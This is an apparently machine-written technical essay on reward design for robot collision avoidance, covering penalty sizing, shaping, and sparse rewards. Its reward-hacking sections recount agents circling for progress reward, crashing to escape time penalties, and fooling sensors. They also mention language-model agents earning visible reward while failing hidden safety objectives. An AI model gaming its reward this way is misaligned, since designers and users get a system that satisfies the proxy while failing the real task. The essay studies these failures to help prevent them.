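The proof also assumes exact values, but most agents approximate them with a neural network. A large penalty makes the value function drop sharply at the edge of the kernel, and a network that smooths out this drop will get the values of nearby safe states wrong. Massiani and colleagues call it an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety when values are approximate. They also warn that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration, and expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

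A more basic difficulty arises when chance makes every movement risky. If standing still is safe, a large enough penalty makes the robot freeze, as it did in room B. If standing still is risky too, no policy is safe in the theorem's sense. Massiani and colleagues expect that penalising failure would then produce worse policies, and they suggest setting a limit on the risk instead.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derived a penalty for worlds with chance by using a weaker definition of safety, under which a safe policy makes the probability of a crash as small as possible. Unless the lowest ordinary reward is already more severe, their penalty is

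$$c = (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{\Delta}$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards per step. The *diameter* $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. The *controllability* $\Delta$ is, roughly, the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of finishing safely. If the safer policy lowers the risk by only $\Delta$, it saves only $\Delta c$ in expected penalty, and that saving may have to make up for a lot of lost reward.

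The paper presents this as the exact threshold, which can't be right in general. For the two routes in room A of the earlier example, the formula gives 10,000, although any penalty above about 57 makes the robot prefer the safer route. At 10,000, the robot would rather wait than take either route. Nangue Tasse and colleagues assume that a policy that never finishes has an unboundedly bad return, so their result doesn't cover freezing.

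In the paper's experiments, the agent estimates the penalty as it learns. Each time it fails, its reward is roughly the lowest value it has estimated so far minus the highest. The paper also tests fixed penalties between 0 and 5 in a small grid world with a lava square and random slips. Large penalties slowed learning, small ones left the agent unsafe, and the learned penalty balanced speed and safety well. In a harder task, where a simulated robot's episode ended as soon as it touched a hazard, the learned penalty led to far fewer failures than a plain learner or two constrained methods. The robot also earned less reward, and the paper describes the policies as very risk-averse.

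### When some risk is acceptable

Many designers would accept a small risk of collision rather than have a robot that never moves. However, a moderate penalty may not produce a moderate risk. Massiani and colleagues show this with an example that has two states, one safe and one failed.

The agent starts in the safe state. Staying there earns nothing. Leaving earns 1 and leads to failure, with the penalty $c$ one step later. The discount factor is 0.1, and the example discounts both the reward and the risk by one step. An agent that leaves with probability $\theta$ therefore has a return of $0.1\theta$ before the penalty, and a discounted risk of $0.1\theta$. If the designer allows a discounted risk of 0.01, the best permitted policy leaves with probability 0.1. With the penalty included, the return is

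$$0.1\,\theta\,(1-0.1c)$$

The agent does best by always leaving if the penalty is below 10, and by never leaving if it is above 10. At exactly 10, the return is zero for every $\theta$. The policy the designer wants then ties with one that always fails and one that never moves, so the learning algorithm has no basis in the reward for choosing among them.

A robot choosing between two routes has the same problem. In room A, the shortcut has a 5% collision risk and the detour 2%. A designer who tolerates an average risk of 3% would want the robot to take the shortcut on one run in three. But the best policy always takes the shortcut if the penalty is below about 57, and always takes the detour if it is higher.

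The general theory of constrained problems guarantees that some penalty makes the desired policy one of the best, but the other best policies may not be acceptable. This difficulty doesn't arise when the risk limit is zero, because the agent can drop every inadmissible action and solve an ordinary problem with the rest. That problem always has a best policy that doesn't randomise. When the limit is above zero, the best policy may have to randomise, and a penalty alone doesn't determine how often.

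### Trade-offs that weights miss

A weighted sum can also miss a sensible compromise. Suppose a robot has three routes:

| Route | Steps | Collision risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 10% |
| Middle route | 35 | 5% |
| Detour | 50 | 0% |

All three routes lie on the *Pareto front*, the set of options for which no alternative does better on one aim without doing worse on another. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1 and a collision carries a penalty of $c$. The middle route beats the shortcut only if $c$ is above 500 and beats the detour only if $c$ is below 300, so no value of $c$ makes it the best of the three.

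On a plot of steps against risk, the middle route lies above the straight line from the shortcut to the detour, in a non-convex part of the Pareto front. A weighted sum of steps and risk can only select points where a straight line touches the front from below, so no choice of weights selects a route in the non-convex part.

This does not matter to a designer who cares only about averages. A robot that tosses a coin between the shortcut and the detour averages 30 steps at a 5% risk, which is better than the middle route. But if every run has to finish within 40 steps, the coin toss fails half the time, when it picks the detour. The middle route is then the safest choice, and no weighting of steps and risk will produce it.

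### Tasks that no reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that in an important sense, no other reward can do better than a weighted sum. They consider *Markovian* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, as the standard model assumes. By their definition, a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, from worst to best. Suppose a designer has separate rewards for goal-reaching and safety and some rule for ranking policies by the two expected returns. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markovian reward reproduces that ranking, a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too.

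Markovian rewards therefore cannot express some natural rules, except in trivial cases. One is strict priority, which compares policies on safety first and on goal-reaching only to break ties. Another is to maximise goal-reaching among the policies that meet a safety threshold.

No finite collision penalty can give avoiding collisions strict priority over reaching the goal for every possible pair of policies. Suppose policy A succeeds in 50% of runs and crashes in 1%, while policy B succeeds in 95% and crashes in 2%. With a reward of 1 for success, A has the higher expected reward only if the collision penalty is more than 45. If B crashed in 1.01% of runs instead, the penalty would have to exceed 4,500. With the success rates fixed, the required penalty grows without limit as the two crash rates get closer.

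Skalse and Abate's result is consistent with the work of Massiani and colleagues on safe value functions, because that theorem covers only the best policies. Skalse and Abate agree that it is easy to find a reward that makes a desired policy optimal, since one exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. They prefer a stricter standard, in which the reward must also rank imperfect policies, because a learner in a complicated environment rarely finds the best one.

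How much this matters depends on what designers want. Giving collision avoidance strict priority would mean sacrificing any amount of success for the smallest reduction in crashes, which few people running a delivery robot would choose. A designer willing to trade crashes against success at a fixed rate can express that preference exactly with a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate show which rankings an ordinary reward cannot express, but not how much a designer loses by approximating one of them.

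Skalse and Abate prove a similar result about caution. An ordinary agent prefers a policy that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise to one that reliably earns 5, because the gamble averages 5.5. For discount factors of at least 0.5, no change to the reward can make the agent more wary of such gambles while preserving the ranking of every conceivable trajectory. A change can work in a particular environment where only some trajectories can occur, but the designer would need to know that environment in detail.

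The result most relevant to collision avoidance concerns *modal* tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. The paper's example is an instruction to always be able to return to the start. "Never enter a state from which a collision is unavoidable" is the same kind of instruction. An ordinary reward can express such a task in any one environment, but no single reward can express it in all environments unless the task doesn't really depend on the environment.

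If a robot moving towards a wall at 2 metres per second needs 2 metres to stop, a penalty for being within 2 metres of the wall starts just in time for it to brake. With brakes half as strong, the robot needs 4 metres, and the same penalty starts too late. A large penalty for the crash itself doesn't require the designer to specify a distance, but how large it must be also depends on the brakes.

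### Keeping more actions open

Even a penalty that makes the best policy safe doesn't encourage extra clearance, as the robot arm and its pillars showed. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, found that a common training technique supplies some of the missing caution. In *entropy-regularised* reinforcement learning, the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choice of action random:

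$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t\left[r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

The *entropy* $\mathcal{H}$ measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices, and the *temperature* $\alpha$ sets the weight of the entropy bonus. If an agent must avoid inadmissible actions, its entropy in any state can be at most the natural logarithm of the number of admissible ones. In a grid world with four moves, this maximum is 1.39 in the open and 1.10 beside a cliff, where one move is fatal. Engineers mostly use the bonus to encourage exploration, but it also gives the agent a larger reward for staying where it has more admissible actions. In the grid-world experiment, raising the temperature made the agent's most likely path longer and moved it away from the cliff.

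No finite penalty makes an entropy-regularised policy completely safe, because the policy gives every action some probability, including the fatal ones. But a large enough penalty pushes the probability of each inadmissible action below any chosen level. It also makes the policy's *mode* safe, which is the version that always takes the most likely action and is often what engineers deploy. The penalty has to grow with the temperature, or the entropy bonus eventually outweighs it.

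The researchers then trained agents without disturbances and tested the modes of their policies with random noise added to the actions. The agents had to balance a pendulum, with a reward that encouraged leaning further than the motor could hold and a penalty of 90 for falling past horizontal. With noise of up to half the largest motor command, agents trained at a temperature of 0.1 avoided failure in 16% of episodes, and agents trained at 0.5 avoided it in all of them. The more robust agents leaned less and earned less reward. The researchers showed this robustness only in experiments and left a proof to future work.

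For a simulated one-legged hopper, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the success rate under moderate noise from 31% to 95%. However, "success" meant only that the hopper avoided failure. At high temperatures, some training runs produced a hopper that stood still, which counted as a success.

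## How do agents exploit rewards for progress and safety?

Any term in a weighted-sum reward can measure something different from what its designers wanted, and agents can exploit the difference. For example, a hopper can stand still and count as a success. Other agents have collected progress rewards without reaching the goal, crashed to escape a time penalty, and fooled the collision sensor.

### Earning progress without arriving

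Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then to ride to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. If the goal is far away and the reward is proportional to the distance gained towards it, each lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius earns the reward for 40 metres of approach, while the ride back goes unpunished.

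OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent steering a boat in the video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish a race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect progress in the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

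Real robots can also learn to circle. *Problem and Setup*, a hobbyist's project log, describes a camera-guided robot that first learned to drive in tight circles for as long as it had room, which didn't surprise its builder, given the reward.

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a list that Victoria Krakovna compiled from earlier lists and readers' submissions, includes other tasks that involve movement:

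| Agent | What earned reward | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer robot (1999) | touching the ball | vibrated against the ball as fast as possible |
| Line-following robot (2004) | staying on the track | reversed along a straight stretch instead of following the curve |
| Evolved virtual creatures (1994) | speed | grew very tall and fell over |
| Player in a Sonic game (2018) | moving right | slipped through the walls of the level |

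The entries are one-line summaries and aren't always exact. For instance, the bicycle is listed as circling the goal, but it circled its starting point.

### Why a round trip should earn nothing

Klassen's slides reduce the bicycle's problem to four places in a row, with the goal after the last one. Each move forwards or backwards costs 1, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to every forward move, so a forward move now earns 2 while a backward move still costs 1. Riding straight to the goal earns 106, but each round trip on the way adds 1. The best policy is therefore to shuttle back and forth until just before time runs out, or for ever if there is no time limit.

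Subtracting 3 from every backward move fixes this. A round trip then costs 2, exactly as it did before the designer added any guidance.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that the slides present, generalised this repair. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which can be any rough measure of how promising the state is. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives the extra reward

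$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is *potential-based shaping*. Over an episode of $N$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The sum *telescopes*: the potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, the first term on the right is zero. If episodes never end, discounting shrinks that term to nothing, provided the potentials are bounded. Either way, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent can't change it because it depends only on where the agent started. For every policy $\pi$,

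$$Q'_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

where $Q'$ includes the extra reward and $Q$ does not. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. Ng and colleagues proved a converse as well: any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best, unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

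Paying only for approach breaks the cancellation. Suppose the robot travels around a closed loop and ends where it began, with $d_t$ for its distance to the goal after step $t$. Without discounting,

$$\sum_t (d_{t-1}-d_t) = 0, \qquad \sum_t \max(d_{t-1}-d_t,\,0) = \tfrac12\sum_t |d_{t-1}-d_t|$$

The first sum is the ordinary progress term, which is zero over any loop. The second counts only decreases in distance to the goal, so it is positive over any loop where that distance changes.

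The ordinary progress term is potential-based only without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that moves one metre forwards and then one metre back gains 0.01, because the loss comes a step later and is discounted more. Even a small time penalty outweighs this gain, but the correct form, $w_p(d_{t-1}-\gamma d_t)$, is just as simple to write.

### Paying only for a new record

*GLST* uses a different remedy for a four-legged robot that visits a chain of goals. Its progress reward is

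$$r_t = \lambda\,\max\big(d^{\min}_{t-1} - d_t,\; 0\big)$$

where $d^{\min}_{t-1}$ is the closest the robot had previously come to the current goal. The robot earns a reward only when it sets a new record. Over the pursuit of one goal, these payments add up to $\lambda$ times the difference between the starting distance and the closest distance reached. A bicycle with this reward would earn something on the first approach of its first lap and nothing more if it repeated the same circle. The designers wanted to encourage steady progress and reduce oscillation.

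This reward also telescopes. Without discounting, it is potential-based shaping with $\Phi = -\lambda d^{\min}$, as long as the state includes the record. Unlike the ordinary progress term, it doesn't penalise a robot for backing out of a dead end. But if the dead end is one metre from the goal, the robot earns no more progress reward until it gets closer than that by another route, which may be long. *GLST* adds a penalty for lingering in places the robot has already visited, to keep it exploring.

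In one simulated test, the complete system reached all five goals of a chain in 79% of runs, timed out in about 10% and collided in 9%. The paper attributes many of the collisions to aggressive corner-cutting and the limits of the robot's perception. A record-based reward removes the incentive to circle, but it still rewards the robot for getting closer until it crashes.

### What potential-based shaping cannot repair

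The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, even if that policy is bad. If the original reward makes it worthwhile to crash or fool a sensor, shaping will help the agent learn to do so.

Shaping can also favour crashing if the designer forgets to set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, in metres, and the robot starts 10 metres away. Without that final zero, a robot that crashes halfway keeps 5 points of shaping reward, the same as under the reward of Xu and colleagues, while one that stays still until the timeout gets none. Setting the final potential to zero adds the remaining distance to each robot's reward, so the robot that crashes gets another 5 points and the one that stays still gets 10. Both then have 10 points of shaping reward, and the crash no longer earns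 more than staying still.

Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged may also speed up learning less than designers hope. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, an agent that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its initial action values. The potential therefore serves as a first guess at those values. According to Klassen, the ideal guess is the true optimal value of each state, which would make learning easy. Straight-line distance approximates that value poorly in a cluttered room because it ignores walls and the risk of hitting them.

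*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two kinds of shaping on a humanoid robot. Potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally, but they were much less sensitive to the weights they were given, which is useful because weights are hard to choose.

Many driving researchers have used riskier forms of guidance. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed shaped the reward, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane. One paper penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best achievable performance, and that a designer may notice only the faster learning.

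### Crashing to save time

If a crash ends the episode, it also ends the time penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 for each step and 1 for a collision, and the robot has 100 steps left. Without discounting, a robot that waits out the episode loses 10, while one that hits the wall on its next step loses only 1.1.

A robot that can reliably reach the goal has no reason to do this. Suppose the goal is worth 10 and lies 50 steps away, and a failed attempt runs until the time limit. A successful attempt then earns 5 and a failed one loses 10, so with success probability $q$ the robot should try for the goal only if

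$$5q - 10(1-q) > -1.1$$

which requires $q$ to be above about 59%. A robot early in training is nowhere near that, so it can learn to crash before it learns to navigate.

Raising the collision penalty above 9.9 makes waiting better than crashing at once. But with a limit of 1,000 steps the penalty would have to exceed 99.9, so the designer would have to retune it whenever the time limit changed. A simpler fix is to add the step penalties for all remaining steps to the collision penalty when the robot crashes. A crash with penalty $c$ then gives a total reward of $-(10+c)$ whenever it happens, and waiting gives $-10$, so crashing is worse by $c$ whatever the time limit.

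Documented examples come mostly from games. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes an agent in Road Runner that killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) name forcing an episode to end early as one of two common forms of reward hacking. The other is "farming", repeatedly collecting small intermediate rewards, as the bicycle and the boat did.

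Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead discouraged crashes by ending the episode. They trained a simulated race car to weave through 15 other cars without an explicit collision penalty, because they didn't want it to keep too far from the track's edges and the other cars. The car earns $5T^2$ at each step, where the throttle $T$ runs from 0 to 1, and receives no further reward after a crash. With their discount factor of 0.99, a car that could otherwise have driven at full throttle forever loses about 500 in discounted future reward by crashing, or 125 at half throttle.

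This reward suits a race with no finish line. If reaching a goal ended the episode, a robot that earned something at every step would have a reason to postpone reaching it. A car that parks forever earns zero from then on, as does one that crashes, so a permanently stuck car loses no reward by crashing.

### Fooling the collision sensor

A large enough collision penalty can make a robot freeze, which avoids the penalty but doesn't reach the goal. An agent may also keep moving and avoid the penalty in a way the designer didn't foresee.

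*Specification Gaming Examples* includes a case from a Twitter post by Custard Smingleigh, who had connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. He wanted it to get around without bumping into things, so he rewarded speed and penalised contact with the bumper sensors. He wrote, "It learnt to drive backwards, because there are no bumpers on the back." The post is an anecdote, with no formula or measurements, but the explanation is plausible because a robot driving backwards could hit furniture without triggering the penalty.

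A simulator can detect contact on every side of a robot, but it may register a collision late or miss it entirely. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes evolved soft robots that sank into the floor between time steps, before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator then pushed them out, and they used the push as free energy. In a navigation task, if the simulator checked for contact only every 0.2 seconds, a robot moving at 2 metres per second would travel 40 centimetres between checks and could pass through a thin partition.

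Sivashangaran and colleagues trained a race car in a simulator that lets it swing its steering from one extreme to the other in a single time step, which no real car can do. Policies that exploit this weave from side to side on real hardware, so the reward function replaces the reward for throttle with a penalty of 2 whenever the car makes such a swing. As printed, the rule applies only when both steering commands are at their exact limits, so a swing between 99% left and 99% right would not be penalized.

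The researchers then put the policy on a one-tenth-scale car, without further training, and ran ten trials for each direction another car could approach from. The best version avoided a head-on collision in 60% of trials, compared with 10% for a conventional planner. It also did better against cars from the left and right, but by only one trial in ten for each direction. These results are encouraging for the policy as a whole, but the paper doesn't test a version without the steering penalty, so they don't show how much the penalty contributed.

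### Rewarding near misses

An agent that is good at finding loopholes can help test other systems. Huck and colleagues trained a simulated factory worker to walk into the path of a mobile robot and cause collisions, to expose faults in the robot's controller. The robot's laser scanners triggered an emergency stop when something came too close, but in one collision the worker had learned to exploit a gap between the areas they covered.

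The worker received a score at every time step. A collision scored between 100 and 200, depending on speed, and ended the episode. A worker at distance $d$ metres from the moving robot scored $e^{-d}$, which is always below 1. This smaller score was meant to guide the worker towards a collision.

With this reward, the worker often learned to step in front of the robot, trigger an emergency stop and move away so that the robot would start again. It repeated this until the 30-second limit, which sometimes stalled the simulations completely. At half a metre, each step earns about 0.61, so, without discounting, about 165 such steps earn as much as the least valuable collision. Huck and colleagues tried ending the episode whenever the worker stayed in the scanner's zone too long without a collision, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

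Huck and colleagues then changed the reward so that the worker received nothing until the last step, when it received the highest score of the episode. Repeating a near miss no longer added to the reward, and they found no further reward hacking. Average running times fell by between 19% and 61%. The new version found more collisions than random behaviour in 24 of 27 comparisons, compared with 19 for the old version. They tested only one robot and don't claim the result holds in general.

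The factory worker's new reward and *GLST*'s progress reward both credit the best moment so far and give nothing for repeating it. *GLST* gives its reward in increments along the way, while the worker received it only at the end. Neither would help with the vacuum cleaner, which exploited what the penalty measured rather than how often it could collect a reward.

### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a mathematical definition of reward hacking. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde R$ the *proxy* reward the agent trains on, and $J$ the expected return of a policy under either. The pair is *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

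$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi) < J_{\tilde R}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi')$$

In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. For example, suppose the true collision penalty in Room A is 100 but the designer uses 20. Switching from the longer, safer route to the short, risky one raises the proxy return from 6.4 to 7.5 and lowers the true return from 4.8 to 3.5.

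If the agent can choose among all policies, including those that randomise, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial and gives every policy the same return.

Expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If two rewards differ by more than a change of scale or an added constant, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other. If the set of policies allows small changes in every direction, it contains two policies where one has a higher return under the first reward but a lower return under the second.

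A proxy can be wrong and still be unhackable when the agent has only a few policies to choose from. In room A, penalties of 100 and 200 both rank the detour first, the shortcut second and waiting last. Suppose the robot can also randomise, taking the detour in 80% of episodes and waiting in the rest. At a penalty of 100, this mixture earns 1.84 and the shortcut earns 3.5. At 200, the mixture earns 0.24 and the shortcut loses 1.5. The two penalties rank the mixture and the shortcut in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable.

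By this definition, nearly every hand-tuned collision penalty is hackable, including one that is off by 1%. The result doesn't establish how much true reward the agent would lose or whether training would find the harmful policy. Improving the proxy isn't guaranteed to improve the true reward, but a slightly wrong proxy may still work well in practice.

### When a better agent does worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how agents trained on flawed proxy rewards behave as they become more capable. They tested nine such rewards in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a video game. They increased the agents' capability in several ways, such as using larger networks or training for longer. The more capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward than the weaker ones.

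In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy motorway. The true aim is a short average journey time, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road, because merging slows down the many cars already on the motorway. The average speed rose, but the stopped car never completed its journey.

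Pan and colleagues found thresholds at which a somewhat more capable agent abruptly behaved in a completely different way and its true reward dropped sharply. A designer who tuned the reward on a small network would have seen the car merge properly and would have had no warning that a larger network would behave differently. The results show that a reward tested on one agent can still fail with a stronger one, but not how common such thresholds are, because the networks were small by present standards and the researchers chose the reward flaws deliberately.

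Pan and colleagues suggested detecting such changes by comparing a new policy with a trusted one. Later work builds the comparison into training. Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) assume that the designer has a *reference policy* that behaves acceptably, and that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $r$ over the states and actions that this policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy. This definition is narrower than that of Skalse, Howe and colleagues, since a slightly wrong penalty counts only if it causes the agent to earn less true reward than the reference policy.

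Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same assumptions. They train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. If both rewards are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and the proxy to have a mean of 0, the improvement in true reward is at least

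$$r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

Here $m$ is the new policy's average proxy reward, and $\chi^2$ measures how much its pattern of states and actions differs from the reference policy's. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and $m$ is 1. If $\chi^2$ is 2, the true reward improves by at least 0.2. If $\chi^2$ is 5, the bound is −0.4, so the true reward might fall despite the same gain in proxy reward. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier method across five simulated environments.

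The bound applies only to policies that stay within the states and actions the reference policy visits. Anywhere else, the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad. If the reference policy had always driven the Roomba forwards, this method would have stopped the Roomba from learning to drive backwards into the furniture, but also from backing out of a corner. The designer has to supply an acceptable policy and estimate how well the proxy matches a true reward that nobody has written down, but no longer has to write a perfect reward.

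## Does a sparse reward prevent reward hacking, and at what cost?

The circling bicycle and the boat in the lagoon both collected reward without finishing their task. A designer can take away that opportunity by rewarding only the result. For the robot crossing a room, with a goal bonus $g$ and a collision penalty $c$, the reward becomes

$$r_t = g\,\mathbf{1}[\text{goal}] - c\,\mathbf{1}[\text{collision}]$$

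With a sparse reward, the robot gains nothing by circling, because it receives no reward along the way. But the designer still has to decide how bad a collision is compared with missing the goal, how to detect both events and when to end an episode. The robot can exploit a mistake in any of these.

### What sparsity leaves in place

Dropping the time penalty does make the collision penalty easier to choose. In the three rooms described earlier, the detour carries collision risks of 2%, 10% and 30%, and the shortcut is riskier in each. A route with risk $p$ now has an expected return of $g(1-p) - cp$. This depends only on the risk, so the robot prefers the detour to the shortcut at any penalty. It prefers the detour to waiting if

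$$c < \frac{g(1-p)}{p}$$

With a goal bonus of 10, the upper limit on the penalty is 490 in room A, 90 in room B and about 23 in the third room. Any penalty below about 23 therefore produces the detour in all three rooms. No single penalty could do this when each step reduced the reward by 0.1.

However, this reward gives the robot no incentive to arrive sooner. Most training algorithms restore that incentive by discounting later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, and assuming that any crash comes at the end of the route, the detour beats the shortcut in room A only if the penalty is above 44. The third room still needs a penalty below 23, so again no single penalty works in every room.

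Sparse rewards also depend heavily on the detector, since they are based on nothing else. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a wheeled robot to drive up to a green sticky note, and counted the goal as reached when the note filled at least 20% of the camera image. If such a detector only counts green pixels, a green cushion could also trigger it. The vacuum cleaner could also have learned to drive backwards under a sparse collision penalty.

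The result also depends on whether a collision ends the episode. If it does, the robot receives the penalty and loses the goal bonus. If the episode continues, a robot that scrapes along a wall to the goal with $g = 10$ and $c = 4$ still earns 6.

Agents can game the reward even in simple tasks. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), language models playing text versions of small grid worlds earned high visible reward while failing hidden safety objectives, and further reinforcement learning didn't correct this.

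### How rarely random movement finds a goal

An untrained agent moves more or less at random, and under a sparse reward it learns nothing about the goal until it reaches it by chance. Suppose a robot in a long corridor moves one step forwards or backwards at random, and each episode lasts 100 steps.

| Distance to the goal | Chance of reaching it in an episode | Episodes per success |
|---|---|---|
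| 10 steps | 32% | 3 |
| 20 steps | 4.6% | 22 |
| 30 steps | 0.27% | 380 |
| 40 steps | 0.0055% | 18,000 |
| 50 steps | 0.000037% | 2.7 million |

Doubling the distance to the goal from 20 steps to 40 makes success about 800 times rarer. Success is even less likely in an open room, where the robot can also miss the goal sideways. Longer episodes help a lot in this corridor. With 1,000 steps per episode, the robot reaches a goal 50 steps away about 11% of the time.

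A collision penalty makes the problem worse if the robot meets obstacles before it meets the goal. For example, a wall could be five steps behind the starting point and the goal 40 steps ahead, with a collision giving a penalty of 4 and ending the episode. The robot then hits the wall in about 62% of its 100-step episodes, and it collides more than 11,000 times for every time it reaches the goal. Its return averages about −2.5 per episode if it moves and 0 if it stands still. The robot will learn this long before it finds the goal, so it is likely to stop moving.

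Gassert and Althoff (2024), in *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, report a case of failed exploration in a task much like the room crossing. A simulated agent had to cross a 10-by-10-unit square to reach a random point on the other side, usually with a line-shaped obstacle in the square. It could move up to one unit per step in each direction, for up to 100 steps. It earned 500 for reaching the goal and lost 1 on every other step. DDPG, a standard algorithm, learned nothing from this reward.

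A dense reward only partly solved the problem. Gassert and Althoff added a reward of 2 for each unit the agent moved closer to the goal and a penalty of 2 for each collision. The agent then moved towards the goal but still failed to reach it precisely, especially when the goal was small. The goals had a radius of 0.2 or 0.02 units, which covered about 0.13% or 0.0013% of the square respectively.

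### Charging for every step

The simplest remedy is to give a reward of −1 at every step until the robot reaches the goal. Without discounting, the return is minus the number of steps, so the best policy reaches the goal fastest. Vasan and colleagues call this the *minimum-time* formulation. The reward still gives the robot no guidance toward the goal, but it can encourage exploration. If the learner's value estimates start near zero, every action it tries turns out worse than expected, so untried actions look better.

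Vasan and colleagues compared this reward with two others on a simulated two-jointed arm that had to move its fingertip to a target. The dense reward penalised distance from the target and gave 1 for each step inside it. The "contact" reward gave 1 for each step inside the target and nothing elsewhere. The researchers trained 30 agents with each reward and tested each agent for 500 episodes.

Agents learned fastest with the dense reward and slowest with the minimum-time reward. But by the end of training, the minimum-time agents reached a large target about three times as fast as the others and a small one about twice as fast. They also stayed on the target longer. When the researchers scored all the agents with the dense reward, the minimum-time agents matched the dense-reward agents on the large target and beat them on the small one. Part of this advantage may come from the definition of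 success, since only the minimum-time task explicitly required the fingertip to come nearly to rest.

The researchers could predict whether training would work by counting how often an untrained policy hit the goal. Their rule of thumb was at least 10 hits in 20,000 steps. In the corridor example, 20,000 steps make 200 episodes, which gives about 64 hits for a goal 10 steps away, 9 for one 20 steps away and fewer than one for goals more than 30 steps away.

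A designer can raise the number of hits by changing the time limit, after which the robot starts again from a new position. A longer limit can lead to fewer hits, because the robot can get stuck somewhere useless. For one real robot arm, limits of 3 and 6 seconds gave about 13 hits each, while a limit of 30 seconds gave about 8. With suitable limits, two real arms and two small wheeled robots learned from camera images to reach their targets, with roughly one to four and a half hours of movement each. None of these tasks included a collision penalty.

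Adding collisions brings back the problem of crashing to save time, if a crash ends the episode. Vasan and colleagues avoid a similar problem with timeouts. When the robot runs out of time, they move it to a new starting position, charge it for the time this takes and continue counting towards the same goal. A designer could treat crashes the same way. If a route takes $n$ steps, ends in a crash with probability $p$, and each crash costs $K$ extra steps before the next attempt, the expected total is

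$$T = \frac{n + pK}{1-p}$$

Only reaching the goal then stops the count, so crashing never saves time, and without discounting, neither does waiting. But the designer still has to choose $K$, which is a collision penalty measured in steps. In room A, the robot takes the detour only if $K$ is above about 620. Discounting can also bring freezing back. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Vasan and colleagues used in training, the total penalty for waiting forever is only 100. At $K = 620$, the total penalty for the detour in the third room is about 210, so the robot does better by waiting.

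### Changing the goal after the fact

*Hindsight Experience Replay* lets a robot learn from failed attempts by changing the goal afterwards. Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0), aims for (4, 0) and ends up at (2, 1). Every step earned −1, so the episode contains no example of success. The algorithm stores a second copy of the episode with the goal changed to (2, 1), which the last step reaches, and recalculates the rewards.

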